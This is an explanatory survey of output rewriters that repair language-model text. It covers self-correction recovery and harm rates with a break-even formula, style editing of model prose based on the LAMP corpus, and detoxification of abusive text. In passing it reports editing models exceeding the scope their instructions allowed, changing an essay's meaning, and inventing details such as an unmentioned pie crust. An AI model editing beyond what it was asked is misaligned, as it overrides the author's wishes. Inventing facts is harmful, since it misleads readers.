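# Which model failures an output rewriter can repair and which it cannot

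## What an output rewriter is and how to measure a repair

Language models make many kinds of mistakes, such as a false date, an insult, a missing allergy in a clinical note, or an incorrect sum. One response is to repair the text after the model has written it. An output rewriter, or corrector, is a model or program that receives a finished output and returns an edited version. It does not change the model that wrote the output (the generator), so the generator will go on making the same mistakes and the corrector has to catch them every time.

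Microsoft describes an output rewriter in its Azure cloud service that compares a model's answer with documents the customer supplies. In its example, the answer gives the latest product as SuperWidget v2.1, but the customer's document lists v2.2, so the rewriter changes the number. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small correctors of 2 to 13 billion parameters and used them to correct the outputs of eleven different generators, including GPT-4, whose parameters they could not change.

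### Retraining, filtering and resampling

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sorts correction methods by whether they act during training, during generation or afterwards. *FactCorrector* (2026), a system that corrects factual errors, still uses this division and belongs to the last group. Retraining changes the generator's parameters and so affects every later output, but customers of a closed model have no access to those parameters. They can still use a rewriter, which can work from the text alone.

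A filter also works on finished text, but it only passes or blocks that text. It never has to improve an answer, and the worst it can do to a good one is block it.

Resampling discards the output and has the generator produce another. It is the main alternative to rewriting, because the tokens used to rewrite an answer could instead be used to generate more attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared the two with equal numbers of tokens, using open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The baseline was to ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. None of the seven methods tested reliably beat it, and at 7 billion parameters the two that rewrite answers in every round scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower. These models are small, and mathematics suits voting unusually well because numerical answers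 can be counted to find the most common one, which isn't possible with essays.

A system can also divide its compute between revising an answer and making fresh attempts. The method in *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) revises an answer until another pass leaves it unchanged, then uses the remaining compute for fresh attempts. It matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks at equal compute.

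### The four parts of a repair

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separates detection (noticing that an output contains an error), location (pointing to where it is) and correction (producing a right version). Li ran the correction tests only on solutions that were already wrong, so they don't measure a fourth part of self-correction, which is leaving alone what was right.

A line of medical dictation shows all four. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe recordings and then correct its own drafts. One draft read "forxa 10 mg tablet", but the speaker had said Forxiga, a diabetes drug.

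- Detection means noticing that something in the line is wrong.
- Location means settling on "forxa" and not, say, the dose.
- Correction means writing "forxiga", which takes some knowledge of drug names.
- Preservation means that "10 mg tablet" comes through untouched. A corrector that fixed the name and turned 10 into 100 would have made the note more dangerous.

Gemini did all of this from the text alone. Text-only correction did worse on other lines in the same data. A speech recogniser had turned "seizure" into "see you soon", and the text-only corrector left it unchanged. The phrase is good English, so the text gives little sign of an error, and the corrector's instructions also forbade adding or deleting words. The corrector was right to change "oxyconosol", but it wrote "oxycontin", an opioid, when the speaker had said "oxiconazole", an antifungal. It also over-edited (changed text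 that needed no change), turning a correct "loss of hair" into "loss of hearing".

Success at one part of a repair does not predict success at another. In Li's tests, GPT-3.5 noticed 81.5% of its wrong mathematics solutions and corrected 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku noticed 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Li suggests that Haiku corrected more errors than it noticed because a model told to check its work may solve the problem again and reach the right answer without recognising the error. The model is then resampling rather than rewriting, and a reader cannot tell which happened from the final text alone.

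### What the corrector can see

A corrector's chances depend heavily on what it has in front of it besides the words it is supposed to fix. Roughly in order of increasing access, it may have:

- The output alone. This is enough for faults that show on the surface, such as a misspelling, a slur or two sentences that contradict each other.
- The prompt as well. Now the corrector can check whether the text answers the question. The correctors of Ji and colleagues work at this level.
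- A source that the output ought to match: a document, a recording, the original of a translation.
- Search results or tests, so that it can look up a claim or run a program and see whether it crashes.
- Many outputs from the same generator. Disagreement among ten answers can mark a doubtful claim, and a pattern across a thousand can show something that no single answer does.
- The generator itself, meaning the probabilities it assigned to its words, its internal activations, or its parameters. A corrector may read these and still leave the generator unchanged.

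Extra information does not always help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave reviewing models 30 pieces of software work with 150 planted errors, sometimes with the original request and sometimes without. The reviewers were scored on F1, which balances the share of errors found against the share of findings that were real. Withholding the request raised the scores of the two weaker reviewers by 2.2 and 3.0 points and made almost no difference to the strongest. Song did not test these differences for significance, so they are only weak evidence.

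The effect of a source is larger. Kudryavtsev and colleagues ran their corrector with and without the audio on three collections of recordings. Without the audio, Gemini introduced errors into 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of the error-free drafts. With it, the rates fell to 2.6%, 1.0% and 2.3%. The audio also increased repairs to transcripts from a separate speech recogniser, from 2.06% to 3.31% of all words in the medical dictation, but slightly reduced repairs to Gemini's own drafts. This may be because Gemini had already processed the recording when it wrote those drafts, so processing it again added nothing.

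The audio may not explain the whole drop in damage, because the instructions changed too. However, the text-only instructions were stricter, which should have kept damage low even without audio. Voxtral, an open model that seldom edits anything, did not show a consistent drop, so audio seems to help mainly by keeping a corrector from changing too much.

### Who does the correcting

The corrector can be the generator itself, a weaker model, a stronger model or a person. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first three on 116 programming-contest problems. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% of them and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. It could see the problem statement but could not run the code.

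When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 programs and broke 13, which lowered Claude's pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%. When each model reviewed its own drafts, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 programs and broke 6, while Claude fixed 3 and broke 3.

How well a model corrects errors depends on its ability, and may also depend on whether it wrote the output itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models tested correct an error more readily when it comes from outside than when it is in their own output, which would favour using a different model as the corrector. Song found some support for this. One review by the generator's own model plus one by another model caught 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the generator's model. But two reviews by the strongest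 outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

Pan and colleagues see a case for automated feedback because human feedback is slower and costs more. People still shape automatic correctors, though. For example, human annotators wrote some of the corrected answers that Ji and colleagues used to train theirs.

### Recovery, harm and the break-even point

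Suppose every output is either right or wrong. Let *a* be the share that is right before correction. The recovery rate *r* is the share of initially wrong outputs that are right afterwards, and the harm rate *h* is the share of initially right outputs that are wrong afterwards.

Out of *N* outputs, (1 − *a*)*N* start wrong, and the corrector turns a fraction *r* of these into right ones. Another *aN* start right, and it spoils a fraction *h* of those. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by *N* gives

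net change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

The change is zero when *r* − *ar* = *ah*, that is, when

*a* = *r* / (*r* + *h*)

This is the break-even accuracy. A generator that starts below it gains from the corrector, and one that starts above it loses.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits self-correction without outside feedback, where a model revises its own answer with no new evidence, tool result or hint, into two probabilities. Confidence is the probability of keeping a right answer (1 − *h*), and critique is the probability of fixing a wrong one (*r*). Accuracy after revision is *a* × confidence + (1 − *a*) × critique, and subtracting *a* gives the formula above.

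*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the counts needed to apply the formula. In both cases below, models revise their own answers. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions, each about a passage.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, right after | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right before, wrong after | 44 | 159 |
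| Wrong before, right after | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong before, wrong after | 708 | 227 |
| Initial accuracy *a* | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Recovery rate *r* | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate *h* | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Break-even accuracy | 64.6% | 86.5% |
| Net change | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models recover 35.0% of their errors. The larger model's harm rate is less than a third of the smaller model's, but it still loses accuracy because it starts with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. If the models swapped starting accuracies and kept their rates, the results would reverse. The larger model's rates would add about 28 points to a generator that starts at 17.4%, and the smaller model's rates would take about 13 points from one that starts at 89.3%.

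The same effect appears within a single benchmark. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, self-correction by five models made 342 answers worse and 233 better. It lowered scores by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, where there were fewer right answers to lose. In 69.6% of the cases where an answer got worse, the main cause was that the model criticised a sound answer and then changed it.

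In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that if a corrector is run repeatedly and *r* and *h* stay constant, accuracy converges on the break-even point, *r*/(*r* + *h*). Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that limit by 1 − *r* − *h*. They call the limit an upper bound, but this is true only for a generator that starts below it, since the accuracy of one that starts above it falls towards it. Their predicted curves stayed close to measured accuracy over five rounds.

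So a better result needs a higher recovery rate *r* or a lower harm rate *h*, and changing only the instructions tends to improve one and worsen the other. Yang and colleagues found that asking Llama-3-8B the question again gave a recovery rate of 29.3% and a harm rate of 9.1%, averaged over three benchmarks. Urging it to find faults raised recovery to 48.7% but also raised harm to 32.2%. On those averages, the break-even accuracy falls from about 76% to about 60%, so the more critical prompt helps only when the generator is less accurate. Fine-tuning on examples of keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones improved both rates.

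*How an experimenter counts errors can distort all of these figures.* A grader usually marks an answer wrong if it cannot find the answer in the text, so a second pass may appear to fix an error when it only puts the same answer where the grader can read it. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) examined twelve combinations of model and task in which the grader could not read many of the answers, and found that changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in content did.

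In the left-hand column of the table, Llama-3.1-8B starts at 17.4% on GSM8K in Zhang's run, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for its predecessor, Llama-3-8B. The comparison is loose because the prompts differ, but a gap that large suggests that many of the initial errors came from the set-up and not from bad arithmetic. The 25.5 points therefore illustrate the formula well but are weak evidence that the model can find its own mistakes.

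Longer texts are rarely right or wrong as a whole, so repairs and damage have to be counted in words or claims. Kudryavtsev and colleagues do this for transcripts by splitting the change in error rate into words repaired, words damaged, and surplus words added or removed. When Gemini corrected its own medical drafts, having the audio made a net difference of only 0.09 points. It reduced damage by 1.72 points, but it also reduced repairs by 0.74 points and left in surplus words amounting to another 1.08 points. Many of those surplus words came from spelling conventions, such as "post operative" where the reference has "postoperative".

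### Deciding in advance when to revise

The table covers two of the 82 model-task combinations in Zhang's study, which tested 29 open-weight models. The study also used a third benchmark, Corr2Cause, which tests whether a model can judge if a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 combinations on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The size of the change varied widely. Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 27.6 points on Corr2Cause, while Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ.

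If revision helps some answers and hurts others, it makes sense to revise selectively. Zhang trained a gate, a small classifier that uses the first answer's format, its length and the probabilities the model assigned to its words to determine whether the answer should be revised.

Chen and colleagues show that the formula extends to this case. If the gate flags a share *t* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones (its false alarms), the net change is (1 − *a*)*tr* − *afh*. If the flagged answers have the same recovery and harm rates as the rest, the net change is positive only when *t*/*f* is greater than *ah*/((1 − *a*)*r*).

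For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, that threshold is 159/122, or 1.3, which means the gate has to flag wrong answers 1.3 times as often as right ones. This is not demanding, but the threshold rises with the generator's initial accuracy. At 99% accuracy and the same rates, the gate would have to flag wrong answers about fifteen times as often as right ones.

A gate helps only if it beats both never revising and always revising. Zhang's gate sometimes did. Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% with every answer revised and 86.0% with the gate. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate scored 0.6 points higher than revising every answer. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, accuracy stayed at 56.1% with the gate, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang also had a selector choose one of the three policies for each combination, and in 10 of the 82 combinations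 the chosen policy was less accurate than the first answers.

Zhang calls the gate and selector results exploratory, and the admitted gaps in the records justify the label.

- Zhang could not match the saved configurations to every row of results, and so cannot show that each gate faced only questions it had not learned from.
- Complete before-and-after records survive for just two combinations, both on GSM8K. In one of them (OLMo-3-7B) accuracy did not move at all, because the procedure kept the first answer unless the model explicitly asked for a change.
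- In three rows the gate supposedly revised every answer, yet its accuracy differs from that of revising every answer.
- An older plot has Llama-3.1-70B falling from 35.5% to 8.3% on GSM8K, while the retained table has it rising to 36.1%.

The transition counts for the two Llama models come from separate summaries, but they reproduce the main results' accuracies before and after revision. They are better supported than the gates. The study includes no commercial frontier model, and harm rates for those models may differ a good deal by task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which included Claude Haiku 4.5 among its models, found that revision made right answers wrong at a rate of at most 2.1% on SAT problems, where a solution is easy to check, and up to 13.25% on two harder general benchmarks.

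## Poor style in model-written prose

A corrector can detect a cliché or a tangled sentence from the output alone, but style repairs are hard to score. Recovery and harm rates don't apply directly to style, so researchers ask experienced readers which version they prefer.

Much of the work on this problem builds on LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), a corpus of 1,057 model-written paragraphs with the edits that professional writers made to them. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, took published paragraphs, mostly literary fiction from the New Yorker, and had GPT-4o turn each one into a writing instruction. They gave the instructions to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) and told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eighteen writers still made about eight edits per paragraph, or 8,035 in all.

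### Seven categories of fault

Eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. The researchers then merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories.

| Fault | Model's wording | Writer's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Cliché | "her mind a whirlpool of restless thoughts" | "unable to sleep" |
| Unnecessary exposition | "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | "cast a long shadow" |
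| Purple prose | "leaving behind a residue of weary resilience" | "She cried without relief" |
| Poor sentence structure | "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | "His words started to slur" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | "a series of whispered concerns among his colleagues" | "Pain was Dr. Arthur Steiger's forte" |
| Awkward word choice | "the sky seemed to hover" | "the sky hovered" |
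| Tense inconsistency | "The first snowflakes began to drift" | "The first snowflakes drifted" |

The last example looks more like awkward phrasing than a tense error, and the writers often disagreed about labels too. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, the overlap between the passages they marked averaged 0.57, where 1 would be complete overlap, but it fell to 0.23 when the category also had to match. One writer called numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché and shortened the phrase, while another called it redundant exposition and deleted it. The location matters more to a rewriter than the label, since both edits removed the comparison to a riddle.

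Awkward word choice made up 28% of the edits, poor structure 20%, exposition 18% and clichés 17%. These proportions were similar for all three models, although GPT-4o wrote somewhat more purple prose and Llama more needless exposition. The quality scores the writers gave did not differ significantly between models, and averaged about 5 out of 10 for non-fiction and 4.5 for fiction.

Newer models are easier to tell apart. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), three models used as detectors (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon) identified almost perfectly which of the three big labs' models had written a text. Their explanations associate GPT with hedging and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and stock clichés. A distinctive style is not necessarily a better one. *SlopBench* (2026) ranks models by surface habits that a program can count,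 such as repeated openings, but it could separate only one model at the end of its table and could not order those in the middle. A list of faults drawn from 2024 models may need additions, since LAMP, for example, has no separate category for aphorisms.

### How the automatic editor works

Chakrabarty and colleagues built an automatic editor out of prompts, using the model that had written each paragraph to edit it.

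1. The first prompt shows the model 2, 5 or 25 examples of paragraphs with the writers' marked passages (spans) and categories. The model then lists the faulty spans in a new paragraph and assigns a category to each.
2. For each span, a second prompt gives the definition of its category, 25 examples of writers' rewrites and the paragraph in question. The model returns a replacement, which can be empty.
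3. The editor substitutes the replacements and leaves the rest of the paragraph as it was.

The third step is a safeguard, because the model cannot alter a sentence that it did not mark. Here is an invented paragraph to show the procedure:

> Ruth opened the drawer and found her father's watch, a poignant symbol of the time they had lost. Grief washed over her like a wave. She puts it on, and memories of him came flooding back.

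An editor of this type might delete the "poignant symbol" as exposition and the wave as a cliché, change "puts" to "put", and simplify the flood of memories:

> Ruth opened the drawer and found her father's watch. She put it on and thought of him.

This is cleaner but rather bare, and the reader still knows nothing about the father.

The best models scored 0.46 for precision in finding the faulty spans that writers had marked, compared with 0.57 between the writers themselves. Increasing the number of examples from five to 25 did not help. Precision doesn't count the faults a model missed.

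### The preference test

Twelve of the writers then ranked three unlabeled versions of a paragraph: the original, an expert's edit and a machine's edit. Three writers judged each of the 200 paragraphs. In half of the cases the machine found the faulty spans itself before rewriting them, and in the other half a writer had already marked them. The table gives average ranks, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

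| Version | Machine found the spans | Writer marked the spans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-edited | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Machine-edited | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Unedited | 2.55 | 2.47 |

Judges put the expert's version first in 65% of rankings and the unedited version last in 60%. In the other 40%, the judge preferred the unedited version to at least one of the edits, so editing did not guarantee improvement. Some of this is taste, since agreement between judges was only moderate (0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1).

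Marking the problem spans for the machine did not improve the rank of its edits, and the researchers conclude that the bottleneck is rewriting rather than detection. The study never directly compared machine edits made with and without marked spans, and the two sets covered different paragraphs, so it could have missed a small benefit, though probably not a large one.

Later evidence on detection is less favourable. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, had copy-editors mark faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. The editors overlapped well on the faulty spans (0.64 to 0.80) but hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop. At most 16% of the characters GPT-5 marked were ones the editors had marked. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task reached 32%. These figures aren't comparable with LAMP's, partly because the editors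 also marked irrelevance and factual errors, which are harder to spot than purple prose.

### Why style suits a rewriter

Most of these faults can be identified from the text alone and repaired in many different ways. For the restless thoughts in the first table, the machine and the writer both substituted "unable to sleep", but "awake" would also have worked. Unlike a wrong sum, a cliché has dozens of acceptable corrections. Deleting it is one of them, and 18% of the writers' edits were deletions.

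Style editors also have more freedom than correctors that must remove abuse without changing the meaning. By the researchers' rough measure of similarity, about 30% of the writers' edits, excluding deletions, changed the meaning. Much of style editing is simplification, which language models do well. Purple prose was the only category where the machine's edits were consistently good.

However, some habits are faults only when they are frequent, and a corrector that reads one paragraph at a time can't detect them. The word "unspoken" is fine in one paragraph, but it appeared in about 15% of LAMP's paragraphs. *MUSE* (2026), a system for writing stories in Chinese, uses scripts to count about twenty habits, including overused dashes and clichés, and compare their frequency with thresholds taken from admired books. Before a new pattern is added to the system, it needs examples that the editor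 should fix and examples that it must leave alone.

### Trained editors and quality scores

The LAMP editor learned from a few examples in its prompt. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, instead fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on LAMP, which they describe as 1,282 pairs of drafts and edits. They trained the models on the full sequence of finding, rewriting and replacing. They also used the pairs to train a reward model that scores the writing quality of a paragraph from 1 to 10.

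The reward model agreed with 74.3% of 4,729 human judgments of which of two texts was better written, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did worse than chance largely because it preferred model-written prose. On one set of pairs, each with one human-written and one model-written text, it agreed with the experts only 7.5% of the time. An editor that used GPT-4o to judge its own work could therefore select for the habits it was supposed to remove.

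The researchers then combined the editor with the reward model. The editor generated 20 edits of each draft, and the researchers discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft and kept the highest-scoring one. Nine writers ranked this edit against a randomly chosen edit and the draft. The average ranks were 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit, 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft.

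Most of the gain came from selection. The random edit was only slightly better than the draft, even though it had already passed the elimination round, so a single editing pass without scoring might not have helped at all. The test also doesn't show whether the best of 20 fresh drafts would have been as good as the best of 20 edits.

### Detail that the draft does not contain

The machine was weakest at adding specific detail. In one LAMP paragraph, a thumping noise keeps a character awake, and her irritation gives way to "a strange, disconnected calm". The writer explained the calm by adding the thought that "she wasn't the only one awake at this hour". The machine added that the thumping was "almost hypnotic", which only repeats the description at greater length.

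In another case, a piece of food writing mentioned "a single, generous vessel". The machine turned this into a deep-dish pie plate and added a golden crust and silky custard. The original sentence doesn't mention a crust. A novelist can invent one, but in a review of a real dish it may be false, and the edit would then have made a vague sentence untrue. Models can also invent details when drafting. The detectors in *Frontier models need only one text* list invented sources and quotations among the marks of Gemini's news articles.

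In the watch example, someone who knew Ruth's father might add that he kept it ten minutes fast so he would never miss a bus. A rewriter could produce that sentence too, but the detail would be a guess. For a memoir, the rewriter would have to get the detail from the author.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested how much supplied content matters by giving models either a 30-word prompt or a detailed one of 150 to 200 words. The models' median quality scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 with the short prompt. With the detailed prompt, the most recent models reached about 7.0, while creative-writing students working from the same details scored 8.6. So content explains only part of the gap. The absolute scores should be read with some caution, because the researchers had retrained the reward model on published human prose that they had assigned high scores themselves, including passages by five of the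 authors in the comparison.

### Drift towards the editor's own style

An editing model may also replace the habits it removes with its own. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The students' own revisions changed the share of any part of speech by less than about 5%. The models shifted the essays in a common direction, and even when told to make minimal edits, they used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns.

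The models also changed the essays' meaning. One student argued that America was not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason and no longer supports the conclusion. The models had also received a human expert's feedback on each essay, some of it about content, which may have encouraged changes beyond grammar. The feedback can't account for all of the drift, since the essays' emotional tone shifted even more without it.

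Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, reach a milder conclusion from 273,420 machine-edited versions of human texts. A classifier using 14 measures, such as vocabulary range and sentence length, separated edited texts from fully model-written ones almost perfectly, but had more trouble separating them from human writing. Editing mainly lowered the proportion of content words. This seems to conflict with the extra nouns and adjectives that Abdulhai and colleagues found, so the direction of the change probably depends on the editor and the kind of text. Neither study covers the editing of model-written drafts.

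In *SlopShape* (2026), rewriting replaced most of the wording but left much of the underlying pattern. Models rewrote 1,450 of their own commercial blog posts span by span, looking for LAMP's seven faults. On average, 73% of a post's 13-word sequences disappeared, and 98.2% of the posts kept every claim. Yet in a check of 20 posts, rewriting changed only 16.0% of the answers to a list of questions about the posts' features, and scoring the same text twice changed 10.9%.

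People also have trouble removing that pattern. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 participants edited model-written drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows. Their edits moved the drafts towards their own styles, but the results stayed closer to the model's style, although the participants felt the results represented them.

Giving the editing model tighter instructions helps only partly. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made broader changes to scientific abstracts than the instructions allowed. The edits raised the weaker abstracts from about the 27th percentile to the 47th on measures of writing quality, but the stronger ones lost coherence. Keeping the models closer to the requested scope reduced the gains for the weakest abstracts.

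Another option is to train the editor on the style it should produce. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trains small rewriters for individual users, to move machine-edited text back towards each user's own style. In its examples, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, edited one passage too little and lost some of the content of another. The 7-billion-parameter model removed stock phrases most consistently but still missed one.

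Training the generator can also leave the rewriter with less to repair. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on an author's books with trained human writers. In one comparison, all three expert readers found the model's imitation of Junot Díaz closer to his style than the human writer's.

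## Toxic wording and harmful content

A rewriter can delete "idiot" from "Your idiot courier has lost my parcel again" and keep the reasonable complaint. But no change of wording would make polite instructions for secretly tracking an ex-partner's phone acceptable.

The complaint is toxic wording, because removing the abusive language leaves an acceptable message. The instructions are harmful content, because the message itself is harmful. A rewriter can often repair toxic wording from the text alone, but it usually needs the prompt as well to recognise harmful content, because the same list of injuries that leave no visible mark could help an abuser or a nurse looking for signs of abuse.

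### Detoxification and its three measures

Text detoxification means removing abuse from a text while keeping its meaning and fluency. Most studies use people's social media posts rather than model outputs, but Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, also suggest using it to guard against abusive replies from customer-support bots. Researchers usually score a rewrite on each part of the definition:

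- Toxicity removed. A classifier estimates whether the rewrite is still toxic.
- Meaning kept. A program turns the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates how similar the lists are.
- Fluency. Another classifier checks the grammar, or a program compares the rewrite with one that a person wrote.

A rewriter can get a perfect score for preserving meaning by returning every text unchanged, or perfect scores for non-toxicity and fluency by replacing every text with "Have a nice day". A common joint score therefore multiplies the three scores for each text and averages the products, so a text that fails completely on one measure scores zero.

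Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, applied these measures to several earlier rewriters and to human rewrites of the same 671 English texts. All figures are out of 100.

| Rewriter | Toxicity removed | Meaning kept | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4 | 59.2 | 97.6 | 54.7 |
| ParaDetox | 90.3 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
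| YOPO | 82.3 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 62.6 |

Among the three systems, the ones that remove more toxicity keep less of the meaning. DetoxLLM is at some disadvantage because it was not trained on this dataset. ParaDetox also gets a higher joint score than the human rewrites used as the correct answers. This probably reflects how the score works more than the quality of the human rewrites, because a similarity measure can reward a rewrite for staying close to the abusive original.

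Researchers can check such scores against human ratings. Protasov and colleagues used about 16,600 rewrites that 20 systems produced from 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages. Native speakers judged whether the original or the rewrite was more toxic, whether the rewrite kept the meaning, and whether it was fluent. The study uses these ratings to test automatic measures, not to rank the systems.

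An older joint score matched the human ratings less well than two newer ones in all nine languages. Its fluency component counts short sequences of letters that a rewrite shares with a human reference, but a good rewrite can use entirely different words. In five languages, including English, that component had almost no correlation with the fluency ratings. Measures that use the original, the rewrite and the reference together did better. Yu and colleagues use a grammar classifier for fluency, so this fault doesn't affect their table, but small differences between joint scores still deserve little weight.

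### How much of the sentence to rewrite

A detoxifier can either replace just the abusive words or rephrase the whole sentence. Replacing just the words leaves the rest of the text unchanged, as it did in style editing, but the result can still be harmful.

Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite 60 English inputs in two ways. In one, the model could rewrite freely. In the other, Park supplied the harmful words and told the model to change only those. Thirty-one people compared the rewrites without knowing which was which. The free rewrite got the most votes on 39 inputs and the restricted rewrite on 15, with no clear winner on six.

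Three of the inputs show what can go wrong:

- One called somebody a waste of space, with an expletive. The restricted rewrite removed only the expletive. The free one, "You don't seem to be contributing much right now", was much milder, and 25 of the 31 people preferred it.
- Another accused somebody of being a liar and a fraud. The free rewrite proposed clearing up a possible misunderstanding, which the speaker had never suggested. Here 23 people preferred the restricted version, which still questioned the person's honesty.
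- A third called a comment "dumb" and told its author to think before speaking. The restricted rewrite changed "dumb" to "thoughtful", so the criticism became praise.

The reasons people gave fit these examples. When people chose the restricted rewrite, they most often said the other version had changed too much (41.7%). When they chose the free rewrite, they most often said the other version had kept too much harmful content (36.0%).

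The two methods performed almost equally on the inputs that Park classed as strongly toxic, but free rewriting won 26 to 1 on the mild ones. Park assigned these classes by rule of thumb and advises against using them to choose a method. The prompts also differed in two ways at once, because one listed the harmful words and asked for local edits, while the other did neither.

GPT-4o judged the same pairs and also favoured free rewriting overall. But when it and the human majority both had a clear preference on an input, they agreed only 67.4% of the time. Because both chose free rewriting so often, chance alone would produce nearly that much agreement.

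Free rewriting can also add content. In *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 10,500 Arabic posts in Modern Standard Arabic and three dialects. Three native speakers then judged all eight rewrites of 300 posts. Depending on the model and variety, the rewrites removed the offence in 87 to 93% of cases, kept the meaning in 86 to 93%, and added content in 12 to 25%. GPT-5 had the highest rates of added content, at about 24% of its dialect rewrites, compared with 13% of its rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic. Since many posts also had to change dialect, some of the additions may not come from detoxification.

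These results come from screened output. The models sometimes refused to rewrite an abusive post or described it instead, and El-Haj had them try again. A reviewer also checked for rewrites that had changed the meaning. A rewriter without these checks would probably do worse.

### Tone and context

A rewrite can also be too polite. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an angry customer whose complaint about a late delivery becomes so polite that the support agent misjudges the problem. In 79 of 100 comparisons, annotators preferred the rewrite that kept the speaker's tone over the more polite one.

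Removing offensive words is easier than making a text non-toxic. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 98.3% of the toxic words that annotators had marked, but a classifier still rated about 19% of its rewrites as toxic. Some of those ratings may be wrong, because the models were supposed to keep the anger.

Context makes the task harder. The classifier passed 96.6% of GPT-4o's rewrites of single sentences but fewer than 56% of its rewrites of longer conversations, in which abuse can build up over several turns. The drop is large, but the exact figure is uncertain because only about 34 of the dataset's 1,556 examples are such conversations.

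### When the abuse is the message

Wang and colleagues also excluded much of their toxic text from the rewriting task. They first removed hate speech and attacks on groups as unsuitable for rewriting. Further filtering left 5,132 candidates, and a model drafted a rewrite of each. The annotators accepted 482 of the drafts, corrected 1,085 and marked 709 of the originals as not toxic. They discarded the other 2,856, more than half, as too toxic to rewrite. Good results on the remaining texts therefore apply to abuse that people had already judged repairable.

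El-Haj's dataset contains some of the harder cases. One post says, in translation, that atheists are cattle. Gemini's version in Modern Standard Arabic says that atheists are deficient in their thinking, which drops the animal comparison but keeps the contempt for the whole group. GPT-5's version says that some atheists lack logic in how they argue about these issues, which is more acceptable because it is a different claim. It is hard to see how a rewrite could keep as much of the meaning as Gemini's while removing as much of the harm as GPT-5's.

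Whether a rewriter should attempt this depends on who will read the result. El-Haj warns that detoxification can weaken legitimate political speech or remove evidence of abuse. A moderator who saw only the polite version of the post might not realise that its author had called people cattle.

### Learning from corrected answers

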